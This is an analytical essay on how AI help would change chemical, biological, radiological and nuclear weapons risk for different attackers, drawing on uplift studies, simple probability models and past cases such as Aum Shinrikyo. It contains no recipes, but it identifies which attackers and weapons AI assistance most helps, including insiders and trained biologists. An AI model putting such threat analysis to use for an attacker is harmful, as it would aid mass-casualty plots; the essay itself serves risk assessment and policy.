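# How the Weapon Type Determines Which Attackers AI Assistance Helps

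## The four weapon types, the kinds of attacker, and what AI can supply

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people through poison, disease, radiation or a nuclear explosion. Governments have tried for decades to stop them spreading, mostly by controlling the materials and equipment needed to make them. The public release of ChatGPT in 2022 added a different worry. Chatbots can't supply materials, but some technology leaders have warned that their explanations might let people build weapons they could not otherwise have built.

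How much AI helps depends on the weapon and the attacker. AI systems mainly supply knowledge, so they help most when knowledge is almost the only thing an attacker lacks for that weapon. A chatbot might help a trained biologist get past a failed experiment, but it would do very little for a group that wants a nuclear bomb and has no way to get the uranium or plutonium.

### The four weapon types

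The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines a chemical weapon as a chemical used to deliberately kill or harm through its toxic properties, and includes munitions and devices designed specifically to release it. Even a substance with a lawful industrial use becomes a chemical weapon once someone intends to use it as one. The treaty also covers precursors, which are chemicals used to make other chemicals, and governments control those used to make chemical weapons.

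Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm humans, animals or plants. They generally have two parts, a weaponised agent and a delivery mechanism, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *What are biological weapons*. An attacker who has only grown an organism therefore does not yet have a weapon. Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, count as both chemical and biological weapons under the treaties, so researchers counting past plots can classify the same case differently.

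A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material. The best-known kind is the "dirty bomb", which combines radioactive material with a conventional explosive. Most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*. The explosive would injure people more than the radiation would, and the wider damage would come from panic, contaminated property and the cost of cleanup.

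A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting atomic nuclei or fusing them. A fission bomb uses uranium or plutonium, while a thermonuclear bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite fusion in hydrogen (World Economic Forum, 2016). Both types require fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

Radiological and nuclear weapons need to be considered separately when assessing how AI could help an attacker, though policy documents often put them in one category, "RN" or simply "nuclear". A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which states make at great expense and keep under guard. A radiological weapon needs a radioactive source instead, and laboratories, medical centres, food irradiation plants and factories use radioactive materials every day, according to the National Academies and the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Radiological Attack*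 (2004).

Diplomats have long treated radiological weapons separately from nuclear ones. In 1948 a UN commission classed "radioactive material weapons" as weapons of mass destruction, according to the United Nations disarmament yearbook for 1985, which added that nobody was then known to have any. Radiological weapons still get their own resolutions, most recently the UN General Assembly's *Radiological weapons* (2023). The draft called on all states not to use such weapons, the United Nations reported when the responsible committee approved it.

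### From a plan to a weapon

An attacker has to complete several stages to make any of these weapons. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study based on surveys and interviews with weapons experts, divide the work into five. The first is research and development. The second is acquisition, which means getting the source materials, the equipment and somewhere to work. Production uses these to make the harmful material in the amount the attacker wants, weaponisation makes it usable as a weapon, and delivery brings it to the target. These stages, preceded by planning, make up the production chain.

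The chain varies in length by weapon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, wrote out a chain for each weapon before testing anything. Their chemical and biological chains run through acquisition, production, weaponisation and deployment. The radiological chain has no separate weaponisation stage. The nuclear chain consists of acquiring fissile material, transporting it and taking it across a border, with no production or weaponisation stage. The nuclear part of the study therefore covers smuggling, and its results cannot show whether AI helps anyone build a bomb.

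Gupta and colleagues also include tasks that have little to do with science, such as protecting oneself from the material and getting past defences. A plot can fail at these tasks even if the chemistry is good.

### The attackers

The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* says that state-sponsored programmes, terrorist or other criminal groups, and lone individuals could all bring chemical weapons back. The same categories work for the other three weapon types if we divide the individuals by training. An untrained individual acts alone and has at most introductory coursework in the relevant science. A trained individual or small group is one or a few people with a degree or laboratory experience in that science but no experience with weapons. An organised group is a non-state organisation with money, premises, several specialists and time. A state programme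 is a weapons effort that a government runs or protects.

"Relevant" matters here, because training does not carry over well. A nuclear engineer who takes up microbiology is, for most purposes, an untrained individual.

The exact boundaries between kinds of attacker are open to dispute. Gupta and colleagues wanted to study non-experts, but they required at least one college-level course in the relevant science for every weapon except the nuclear one. They argue that someone with no scientific education cannot act on a model's instructions. They set no minimum for the nuclear scenario because introductory physics courses teach little about weapons design and nothing about smuggling. They also excluded people with a relevant degree because, in their view, such people already know enough to plan or carry out an attack without AI.

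The lower limit seems reasonable. The upper limit may work as a rule for recruiting participants, but it is harder to accept as a claim about the world, because a biology degree does not cover weaponisation. A graduate who has a laboratory and lacks one piece of knowledge is the kind of attacker for whom a good answer could make the difference between failure and success, and a study that excludes graduates cannot measure that effect.

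An insider is a person in any tier whose job gives them lawful access to dangerous material or facilities. Most controls exist to keep material away from attackers, and an insider is already past them. For a radiological weapon, an employee with modest training may be better placed than a wealthy group with no access, and may lack only knowledge that a chatbot can explain.

### What AI can and cannot supply

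A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude can explain, plan and troubleshoot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, such models can provide instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons and guidance on technical and regulatory obstacles. Much of this information is already on the internet, but a model provides it faster and answers the user's specific question, so the user doesn't have to read many papers on related ones. Models can also help with procurement. For biological weapons, Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help less experienced people work out what materials and equipment they need and where to find them.

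Developers train specialised scientific design tools on biological or chemical data to predict the properties of molecules, proteins or genomes, or to propose new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which researchers used such a tool to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. The designs often fail and must be tested in a laboratory to find the ones that work, which favours attackers who already have a laboratory and people to run it. Access to the tools is less of an obstacle, since one survey cited in the same report found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Developers are also adding chat interfaces that let users operate the software without knowing it well, but there is little research on how much this helps beginners.

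Neither kind of system supplies material, a place to work or practical experience. Sources disagree about whether AI can pass on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing, such as the feel for when a procedure is going wrong. Bajema and Zarka hold that AI cannot teach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

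The two claims can be reconciled. Part of what an experienced scientist knows is how to diagnose problems, such as the likely reason a culture died. Diagnosis can be put into words, and a model can evidently do that. The rest is dexterity and judgement under pressure, which people acquire through repetition. A high troubleshooting score is evidence only of diagnostic ability, because the test does not involve fixing the problem. Bajema and Zarka themselves allow that AI can suggest troubleshooting steps. The claim that AI cannot supply tacit knowledge is therefore too strong, but the need for hands-on skill remains a real obstacle.

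Bajema and Zarka stress that public models can produce plausible falsehoods and that a user needs expertise to catch them. Several of their interviewees thought that an actor who needs AI for basic technical questions probably couldn't put the answers into practice anyway. These are expert opinions from 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes, so the point about falsehoods has probably weakened. The point about putting answers into practice depends much less on how good the model is.

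Automation could change what AI supplies to attackers more than better answers would. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warned that partial automation of research may spread laboratory skills that used to act as barriers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the distinctive danger comes from systems that combine knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution. This is still a forecast. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) reports no public evidence that an AI agent has independently procured biological materials or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. To use an automated laboratory, an attacker would also have to own one or gain access to one.

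### Uplift and its baseline

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with other public tools, such as a search engine. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from the first page of search results therefore gives no uplift. To measure uplift, researchers give one group the model and another group only the other tools, then compare how well each does the same task. Laws and weapons treaties restrict what the task can be, so researchers often use a harmless substitute.

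The choice of baseline can determine how much uplift a model appears to provide. Suppose a novice's work earns 20 points out of 100 with a search engine, 34 with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and 35 with a new commercial model. The new model's uplift is 15 points against the search engine but 1 point against the open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the second kind of comparison and describes Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That may be a fair argument for releasing one more model, but it does not show that attackers are no better off than they were with a search engine. If every developer reasons this way, the baseline rises with each release while each developer reports almost no uplift.

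Knowledge tests are even weaker evidence because they involve no attacker. The same developer reports Beam's results on a public set of chemistry questions and cautions that higher accuracy alone does not demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability.

### Newly able, or only faster

"Uplift" can mean that AI enables someone to build a weapon they could not have built before, or that it helps an already capable attacker work faster, at lower cost or with less risk of detection. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help to the less skilled and call help to the already capable "raising the ceiling". Most studies use "uplift" for both, so readers have to check which one a given number describes.

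AI can enable people who could not otherwise carry out an attack, which increases the number of capable attackers. It can also speed up those who are already capable, which doesn't increase their number but gives police and intelligence services less time to notice a project. Developers' safety rules mostly concern newcomers, though whether newcomers benefit most is still debated, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For biological weapons, the experts in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, an October 2026 Romanian report that relays the Guardian, see the more immediate risk in organisations that already have the necessary resources. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says in the report that AI amplifies the existing expertise of such organisations but does not remove the need for it.

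### Capability and intent

All of this concerns what an attacker could do. A threat also requires intent, and Bajema and Zarka complain that people writing about AI and biological weapons tend to forget it. They note that information about causing harm with biology has become easier to get over the past three decades, but few non-state actors have moved from interest to action. Guns and conventional explosives are easier to obtain and control, so an attacker who wants to kill people has little reason to use biological weapons. Most of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that AI changes this for most actors.

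The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but perhaps less than it seems, because intent and capability are linked. Some people may have shown no interest in these weapons because they thought them out of reach, and more of them may try if AI makes the work easier or merely makes it look easier. Nobody can estimate the size of that effect from a history in which the work was hard.

Controlled studies also cannot show how many people are determined to attack, because they fix intent in advance. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant an attacker persona with a life history and a motive, then asked for a plan. Such a study can estimate what a determined person would manage with AI, but the number of determined people has to come from the record of real attempts.

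## Why AI help depends on which input is scarce

Besides knowledge, an attacker needs material, equipment, a place to work, practical skill and a way to reach the target without getting caught. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage stops the attempt. If an attacker has no material, for example, more of any other input does not help. Similarly, a baker with flour for two loaves and yeast for ten can bake only two loaves, even with more yeast.

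### Two models of an attempt

The product model treats an attempt as several things that must all go right. If K is the chance that the attacker knows what to do, and R is the chance that everything else works out once they know it, the chance of success is K × R. Manual skill belongs in R because a chatbot can explain why an experiment failed but can't make the attacker better with their hands.

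Analysts built models like this long before chatbots existed. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) estimates the global risk of nuclear theft and terrorism. Its formula adds up the chances of getting nuclear items by several routes, then multiplies the total by the chance of turning them into a usable weapon and the chance of delivering it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to biological attacks, dividing an attack into six stages and naming the main barrier at each. Planning is mostly an information problem, while later stages depend more on physical access and tacit knowledge.

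In the weakest-link model, the chance of success is the smaller of K and R. Neither can exceed 1, so their product, K × R, can never be larger than that smaller value.

Which model fits better depends partly on how often the attacker can try again. An attacker with one chance can fail at any step through bad luck, so every improvement helps a little, as in the product model. A patient group can repeat a step until it works. Only problems that repetition can't fix will stop such a group, which is closer to the weakest-link model.

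### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions under test, such as that a non-state group has almost no chance of getting fissile material, so they are not evidence for those assumptions. AI help raises K and leaves R unchanged.

| Attacker and weapon | K without and with AI | R | Product model: chance of success | Ratio | Absolute gain | Weakest-link model: chance of success |
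|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state group, nuclear | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 to 0.00004 | 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 (no change) |
| Untrained individual, chemical | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.012 | 1.2 | 0.002 | 0.02 (no change) |
| Trained biologist, biological | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| State programme, any weapon | 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 1.06 | 0.04 | 0.8 (no change) |

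The nuclear group learns the most and has the highest ratio, but its absolute gain is the smallest in the table. The state programme's absolute gain is the largest, more than a thousand times the nuclear group's, although its ratio is the lowest. In the weakest-link model only the biologist gains, because knowledge was the scarcest input only for the biologist. That gain stops once K reaches 0.2 and equals R. After that, a better chatbot would add nothing unless the biologist also got a better laboratory or more practice.

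Real estimates also depend heavily on the analyst's inputs. Bunn found that one plausible set of inputs implied a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade. No such attack happened, but that is only weak evidence against a 29% forecast. The problem is worse for biological weapons because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, there have been no sophisticated modern attacks to check the estimates for each stage against. The models are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for producing a probability.

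### Ratios and absolute gains

The ratio and the absolute gain differ because only the absolute gain depends on whether the attacker can get material. In the product model, the chance of success is K times R both with and without AI, so R cancels when we divide one by the other, leaving the new K divided by the old K. The absolute gain is the increase in K multiplied by R, so it shrinks towards zero as material becomes harder to get.

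This is why ratios of uplift cannot be compared across weapons. AI could quadruple a group's chance of success and still leave it almost certain to fail, while a 6% relative increase could give a state programme a far larger absolute gain.

The same problem affects the rules researchers use to decide whether uplift is large enough to worry about. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used a ratio of 2 as a threshold in trials of expert help, according to Anterola and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues require an absolute increase of at least 10% of a measure's range. In the product model above, a threshold of 2 would flag the nuclear group and the biologist, while the 10% rule would flag nobody. In practice, researchers apply both rules to scores for plans or protocols, not to the chances of carrying out a real attack.

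Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed. If one participant in 50 succeeds without AI and three in 50 succeed with it, the ratio is 3, but the difference is only two people. Anterola and colleagues give a similar warning about Anthropic's published ratios, which came from small samples and had no confidence intervals.

Absolute gain is the better measure of who acquires a working capability, but expected harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success does. If a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people, a gain of 0.00003 adds three expected deaths per attempt. If a chemical attack would kill ten people, a gain of 0.002 adds 0.02. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a government might still worry about a very small chance of a nuclear attack.

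Righetti (2025) offers a more realistic case in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He models attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people that set off an epidemic, and asks what would happen if future AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. In his scenario, the share of people able to make a virus in a laboratory rises from 20% to 40% among those with doctorates in laboratory biology, from 1% to 11% among those with a bachelor's degree in any STEM subject, and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else.

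Bachelor's graduates gain the most by ratio (11 times, against 2 times for the biologists), but the biologists gain the most in percentage points (20, against 10 for the graduates). The ranking changes again if we count people. Righetti assumes there are about 150,000 such biologists, 20 million bachelor's graduates and 200 million others, so his percentages imply about 30,000 newly able biologists, 2 million graduates and 1.8 million others. He also assumes that the biologists are more likely to try, which raises their share of the risk.

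Together, his assumptions raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13% respectively. He assumes the increases in ability, so the result shows what a given amount of uplift would imply but doesn't show whether AI provides it.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Holding R fixed may be the most doubtful choice in the worked example, because knowledge can sometimes help an attacker get material. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help attackers find chemical suppliers and get around export controls, although they still think large quantities of precursors would be hard to obtain. Suppose such help doubled R for the untrained individual, from 0.02 to 0.04. Their chance of success in the product model would rise from 0.01 to 0.024, an increase seven times as large as the one from better chemistry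 knowledge alone. They would now also gain in the weakest-link model. Doubling R for the nuclear group would leave its chance of success below one in ten thousand. Advice on procurement therefore matters much more when the material is traded commercially than when it is guarded by states.

An attacker may also have several ways to complete the same stage. If two independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.19. Anterola and colleagues treat both acquisition and delivery of biological weapons this way, and warn that a model with only one route understates the risk. They also argue that laboratory automation and AI systems that guide people at the bench are weakening physical barriers. None of the work they cite demonstrates a complete path to a weapon, so they find the weakest-link argument reassuring for now but think it needs continued checking.

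Another common objection is that the stages are not independent, since a team that succeeds at one difficult laboratory task will probably be good at the next. The product model still works if each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier stages, as Anterola and colleagues define theirs. But the dependence causes errors when analysts multiply averages. Suppose half of all attackers have a 0.9 chance at each of two stages, and the other half have a 0.1 chance at each. Multiplying the average of 0.5 per stage suggests that 25% will complete both. The true figure is 41%, because the same attackers tend to succeed twice. Estimating the probabilities separately for each kind of attacker avoids much of this error.

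AI could also ease several stages of an attack at once, in which case small gains at each stage multiply. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many attackers with few resources or the few with great resources pose the greater biological risk. In their model, a powerful attacker is the more likely source of an event when an attack requires many steps, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

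Suppose a strong attacker has a 0.9 chance of completing each step and a weak one has a 0.5 chance. The strong attacker is then about 60 times as likely to complete a seven-step task, but only about six times as likely to complete a three-step one. A modest surplus of weak attackers would make up for the gap on the three-step task.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this result to argue that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could increase risk without completely solving any one stage. It subjectively estimates that ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier. If each of the four became 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise about fivefold. Righetti heard a similar view from experts, many of whom compared the barriers to layers of Swiss cheese. Removing one layer raises the risk, but by less when the other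 layers are strong, and removing several can multiply it. The argument is weaker if AI doesn't make the hardest step easier, because most attackers would still fail there.

Attackers can also switch weapons. Someone choosing purely on the chance of success would pick their best option, so AI help with an inferior option might change nothing. For example, a person with a 0.012 chance of success with one weapon would have no reason to switch to another if AI raised their chance with it from 0.005 to 0.011, even though that more than doubles it. But a chatbot might point someone towards a weapon that suits the access they already have. It is unclear how often this would happen. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed complained that risk analysts expect too much novelty from attackers, when most non-state actors stick with methods they know.

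Finally, correct answers raise K only if the user can apply them. In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, twenty participants without a science background each used one of two AI systems to write a plan for a biological task. Nine of the ten who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used the other system. Everyone had AI help, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done without it, and strict scoring could also have produced many zeros. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that users gain all the knowledge a chatbot can provide.

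### AI can only help where it has data

The worked example also assumes that AI can raise K for every weapon. Bajema and Zarka argue that whether it can depends on data. AI systems learn from large amounts of relevant material, so they can help directly only with the parts of weapons work that someone has turned into data. They can also improve processes that computers and machines already run. For much of the rest, the relevant data are scarce, private or secret.

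Chemistry has the fewest gaps of this kind, since chemical data are more accessible than biological data. Private companies hold more and more of the biological data, while public databases are losing funding. There is also little data on weaponising biological agents, because that stage has few civilian uses. For nuclear weapons, the basic science is simple and openly documented, but critical design details remain classified. The example raised K from 0.1 to 0.4 for a non-state nuclear group, so it was probably too generous given that secrecy, and the group still gained almost nothing.

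AI should help most where information is scattered or takes expertise to apply. Plentiful data do not guarantee much uplift, because a search engine can also find well-documented facts. The example therefore gives the untrained chemical attacker a high K even without AI, and only a small increase with it.

Many people also seem to have underestimated how much AI systems can learn from ordinary scientific text. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that language models were unlikely to present a risk if they lacked specialised biological data or capabilities and could not interact with other stages of an attack. General-purpose systems such as o3 have since outscored most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That weakens the argument that AI needs specialised data to help with laboratory troubleshooting, but it is only weak evidence about weaponisation, where much less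 relevant text exists.

States are a partial exception because they can train AI systems on their own secret data. Established nuclear powers may gain little, since they have already refined their designs. Bajema and Zarka think a less experienced state that obtains such data could gain more, and they warn that digitizing weapons information makes it easier to steal.

### What the argument predicts for each weapon

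AI should make almost no difference to whether a non-state group can build a nuclear weapon, because the scarce input is fissile material. If this is right, past attempts failed because the groups could not get enough of it, and better designs or plans would not have helped. A group that had enough material and failed only because it lacked design knowledge would be strong evidence against this view. AI could speed up a state programme somewhat, particularly one with good data and less experience.

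For radiological weapons, access to a radioactive source should matter much more than scientific training. The worked example leaves these weapons out because R differs so much between an insider and someone with no access. AI could help an insider a lot. With the same help, an outsider might produce a much better plan but would still have no source. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological plans, which fits this prediction but doesn't test the part about access. The prediction would be wrong if people without access had often succeeded once they knew what to do.

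With chemical weapons, AI should help untrained individuals little more than a search engine does, unless it helps them obtain controlled materials. Trained chemists and organised groups should make better use of good advice because they have more of the other inputs. If so, past attackers should have had more trouble with precursors, production and delivery than with finding out what to make. Many cases of well-supplied groups failing because they lacked published chemistry would count against these claims.

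The largest change in who can build a weapon should come in biology, among trained individuals and small groups who already have somewhere to work. AI should improve untrained people's written plans more than their laboratory work. If controlled trials find that AI lets novices do practical work about as well as trained biologists, hands-on skill is a weaker barrier than the example assumes. The prediction can also be tested against history, because it requires that at least some groups with ample money and equipment failed because they lacked know-how.

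## Chemical weapons: what past attempts and precursor controls show

Past chemical attackers mostly had more trouble making and delivering a weapon than finding out what to make, as the argument from scarce inputs predicts. Whether precursors held them back depended on the chemical. Governments control the ingredients of military agents, such as nerve agents, but attackers can also use toxic chemicals that industry makes and sells in bulk.

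### Known plots and attacks

The *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* records attacks, failed attempts and plots since 1990. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles it from public sources. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The database covers only people with an ideological motive and excludes those with criminal or personal motives (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014).

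Gupta and colleagues used the POICN database to work out how often real plots succeed. They cite 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, of which 214 (55%) led to a release. Only 11 caused 100 or more casualties (3% of the plots and 5% of the releases). The count excludes plans too vague to show real intent and cases where someone held a chemical weapon only to make threats.

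Most known plotters managed to release something toxic, but very few hurt many people. The 55% figure probably overstates what a new plotter could manage, because people who give up quietly leave no public record. On the other hand, police stop some plots that would otherwise have ended in an attack.

*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) extends the record to June 2024 and counts 593 events, 77% of which involved a chemical. Attacks killed at least 546 people over 35 years, counting all four weapon types together. No year after 2017 had more than ten events, so there was no visible surge between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and mid-2024. This is weak evidence about AI, because plots often come to light late and chatbots have improved a great deal since then.

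Most of these attackers had little relevant skill, according to Binder. A companion database, which includes criminals, covers 541 individuals, three-quarters of whom pursued chemicals. Twelve people who acted alone each killed at least five others, killing 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and the researchers could confirm an advanced education for only one.

Looking only at ideological attacks would miss these cases and underestimate what untrained people can do. The consortium has since started a database of criminal events, most of them from 2014 to 2023. The first 71 events caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries, and insiders were involved relatively often. A criminal group in Hawaii, for example, diverted a toxic industrial chemical from a company that used it lawfully and released it in nightclubs. People like this already had access to the chemical and knew enough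 to use it, so a chatbot would have added little.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese doomsday cult with its own premises and members with science degrees, had far more resources than most plotters. It began work on chemical weapons in 1993 and released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people and sent thousands to hospital, but Aum had wanted to kill far more. It had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked as intended.

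In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues examined, with the help of insiders, the difficulties the cult ran into. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, had already argued that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel. With chemical weapons, he said, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The failure of Aum's biological programme, noted in NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, fits this view.

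Danzig's remark applies to people with the right training, which Aum's chemists had. The recipe was enough for them to make a nerve agent but not to run a factory. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's engineering failures to capricious leadership, unchecked fantastical thinking, and the constraints of its ideology.

Aum therefore had access to both published chemistry and precursors. It struggled with large-scale production and delivery, and bad management made both harder. AI might have helped with some of the engineering, but it would not have fixed the leadership. Aum got its precursors before the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, came into force in 1997. A similar group might find them much harder to get today.

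### The Islamic State and the Syrian government

The Islamic State controlled territory, which Aum never did. After seizing the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it had laboratory equipment, precursors and captured stocks of industrial chemicals. Strack (2017), in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, counts at least 76 chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria over three years. The group first used the captured industrial chemicals. From 2015 it also made its own military agent and fired it at its enemies, which no non-state group had done before.

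*Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018) counts possibly 37 attacks, about half as many. Both counts rely on public reports, many of them unverified. Whichever count is closer, the attacks did little harm for the effort involved. Binder and colleagues attribute one confirmed death and 39 probable injuries to the agent the group made itself.

*Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent was of relatively poor quality and that the group failed to weaponise it properly or develop an adequate doctrine for using it. These failures came partly from a lack of knowledge, which is a problem for the claim that chemical knowledge is widespread. Strack writes that the knowledge needed to make the agent is widely available and takes little expertise. The group seems to have lacked practical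 weapons engineering skills, which are harder to learn from published sources. AI might help a similar group with the parts of that work that people can put into words.

But better engineering would not have protected the programme from the American-led airstrikes that hit its specialists and facilities. Strack found no recorded chemical attacks in the months after the group lost Mosul in 2017. By then the group was also dropping explosives from small drones, which were cheaper and easier to use than chemical weapons and had a similar psychological effect.

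Aum and the Islamic State are unusual because both obtained the precursors for military agents. A group that can't get them may never start a programme that anyone notices. The famous cases therefore make obtaining precursors look like less of an obstacle than it probably is.

The Syrian government under Bashar al-Assad had none of these shortages. It had run an extensive chemical weapons programme, and during the civil war it repeatedly used both a nerve agent and an industrial gas. In 2014 the OPCW removed the last of Syria's declared stocks, but Strack judged that the government had almost certainly kept some. Political risk limited its use of chemical weapons more than a lack of any technical input did. Reinhold and colleagues argue that if member states enforce the treaty loosely, other governments may decide that they can get away with small attacks.

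### Help from a distance

In two smaller plots, someone with more knowledge guided the plotters remotely, which is closer to the help a chatbot might offer. In one of them, in Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State contact in Syria told two brothers how to build a device to release a toxic gas. The brothers got some of the precursors, but Australian police thought they were still a long way from a working device, according to Strack.

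In Germany in 2018, an Islamic State supporter with no scientific or laboratory experience made small amounts of a plant toxin using instructions from contacts in Tunisia. Police arrested him before he could attack. Reinhold and colleagues think an AI system could in principle have given him similar instructions, but they doubt that the weapon he planned would have worked well.

The German case shows that written advice can get a complete beginner through some production work, which counts against the idea that the skill barrier is insurmountable. But the man chose a toxin, so he avoided the precursor controls he would have faced with a nerve agent. Neither plot produced a working weapon, but police ended both, so nobody knows how much further the advice would have taken the plotters.

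### How precursor controls work

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors can't monitor every chemical, so the treaty also lists some in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and close precursors that have almost no peaceful use, and states may make only small amounts for purposes such as research. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have served as weapons or precursors but are also made by industry in large quantities. Member states must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals, and the OPCW can inspect them.

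Export controls also let governments check individual sales. A company generally needs a government licence to sell a listed chemical abroad, and officials can ask who the buyer is and what the chemical is for. The Australia Group, an informal forum of 42 states and the European Union, keeps common lists of the precursors, toxins and manufacturing equipment to be controlled. China and Russia do not belong to it, though many other non-members use its lists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires every UN member to take legal and practical steps to keep chemical weapons from non-state groups.

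These controls work best on chemicals with few lawful buyers. An order for a close precursor of a nerve agent stands out because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to place one, whereas thousands of businesses buy common industrial chemicals every week. Requiring a licence for every sale of those common chemicals would burden ordinary industry and make suspicious orders hard to find among the harmless ones. The treaty bans their use as weapons, but this does little to limit their supply.

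Access to precursors is therefore a plausible limiting factor only for military agents, and mainly for non-state attackers without territory, since a state with a chemical industry can make many precursors itself. Attackers who use industrial chemicals are more likely to struggle to get enough of the chemical and deliver it effectively, which limits the harm but does not prevent attacks.

This split also bears on which weapons AI developers test for. In 2024 OpenAI said it concentrated on biological threats because they had the lowest barriers to entry among weapons capable of catastrophic harm. Reinhold and colleagues call this "highly debateable and probably wrong", noting that attackers have used chemical weapons more often in recent years. They may disagree because OpenAI was concerned with catastrophes. The databases suggest that chemical attacks are easier to carry out, but very few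 have hurt even 100 people.

### Whether software weakens the lists

A control list can only stop sales of the chemicals on it. *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025) argues that AI and other computational tools will let people find unlisted chemicals that can replace listed ones. Governments update the lists slowly. By Jogalekar's count, 27 months passed between the first use of a new type of nerve agent and its addition to the treaty's schedules. He also thinks chatbots will make specialised chemistry software easier for non-specialists to use.

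If he is right, AI would add to attackers' knowledge and also raise R, the product model's term for everything besides knowledge, by helping them get around precursor controls. A low R is probably what keeps most non-state attackers away from military agents.

The best-known evidence for this worry is a 2022 study. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, working with a Swiss government laboratory and King's College London, tested whether software for designing medicines could design poisons instead. The software proposed 40,000 molecules, and the researchers' model predicted that some would be more toxic than a known nerve agent. They did not publish the list, so nobody else could check the predictions.

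The result showed how quickly software could propose candidates, but turning a candidate into a weapon takes much more. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chemical weapons chapter in Reinhold and colleagues, mentions the objection that new agents would be unreliable and unnecessary because existing ones are toxic enough. He also notes that states made fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the Cold War. A weapon needs suitable physical properties as well as toxicity, and few chemicals have both. The objection to new agents is weaker against Jogalekar because he also worries about unlisted ways to make existing ones.

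Avoiding a listed precursor probably makes the chemistry harder. Someone who departs from established methods has less past experience to draw on and must solve more problems alone. They still have to make enough of a substance that could kill them, handle it and deliver it. Software may therefore ease the shortage of precursors but increase the skill required. That might suit an experienced chemist, but it would not help someone who couldn't follow the established method.

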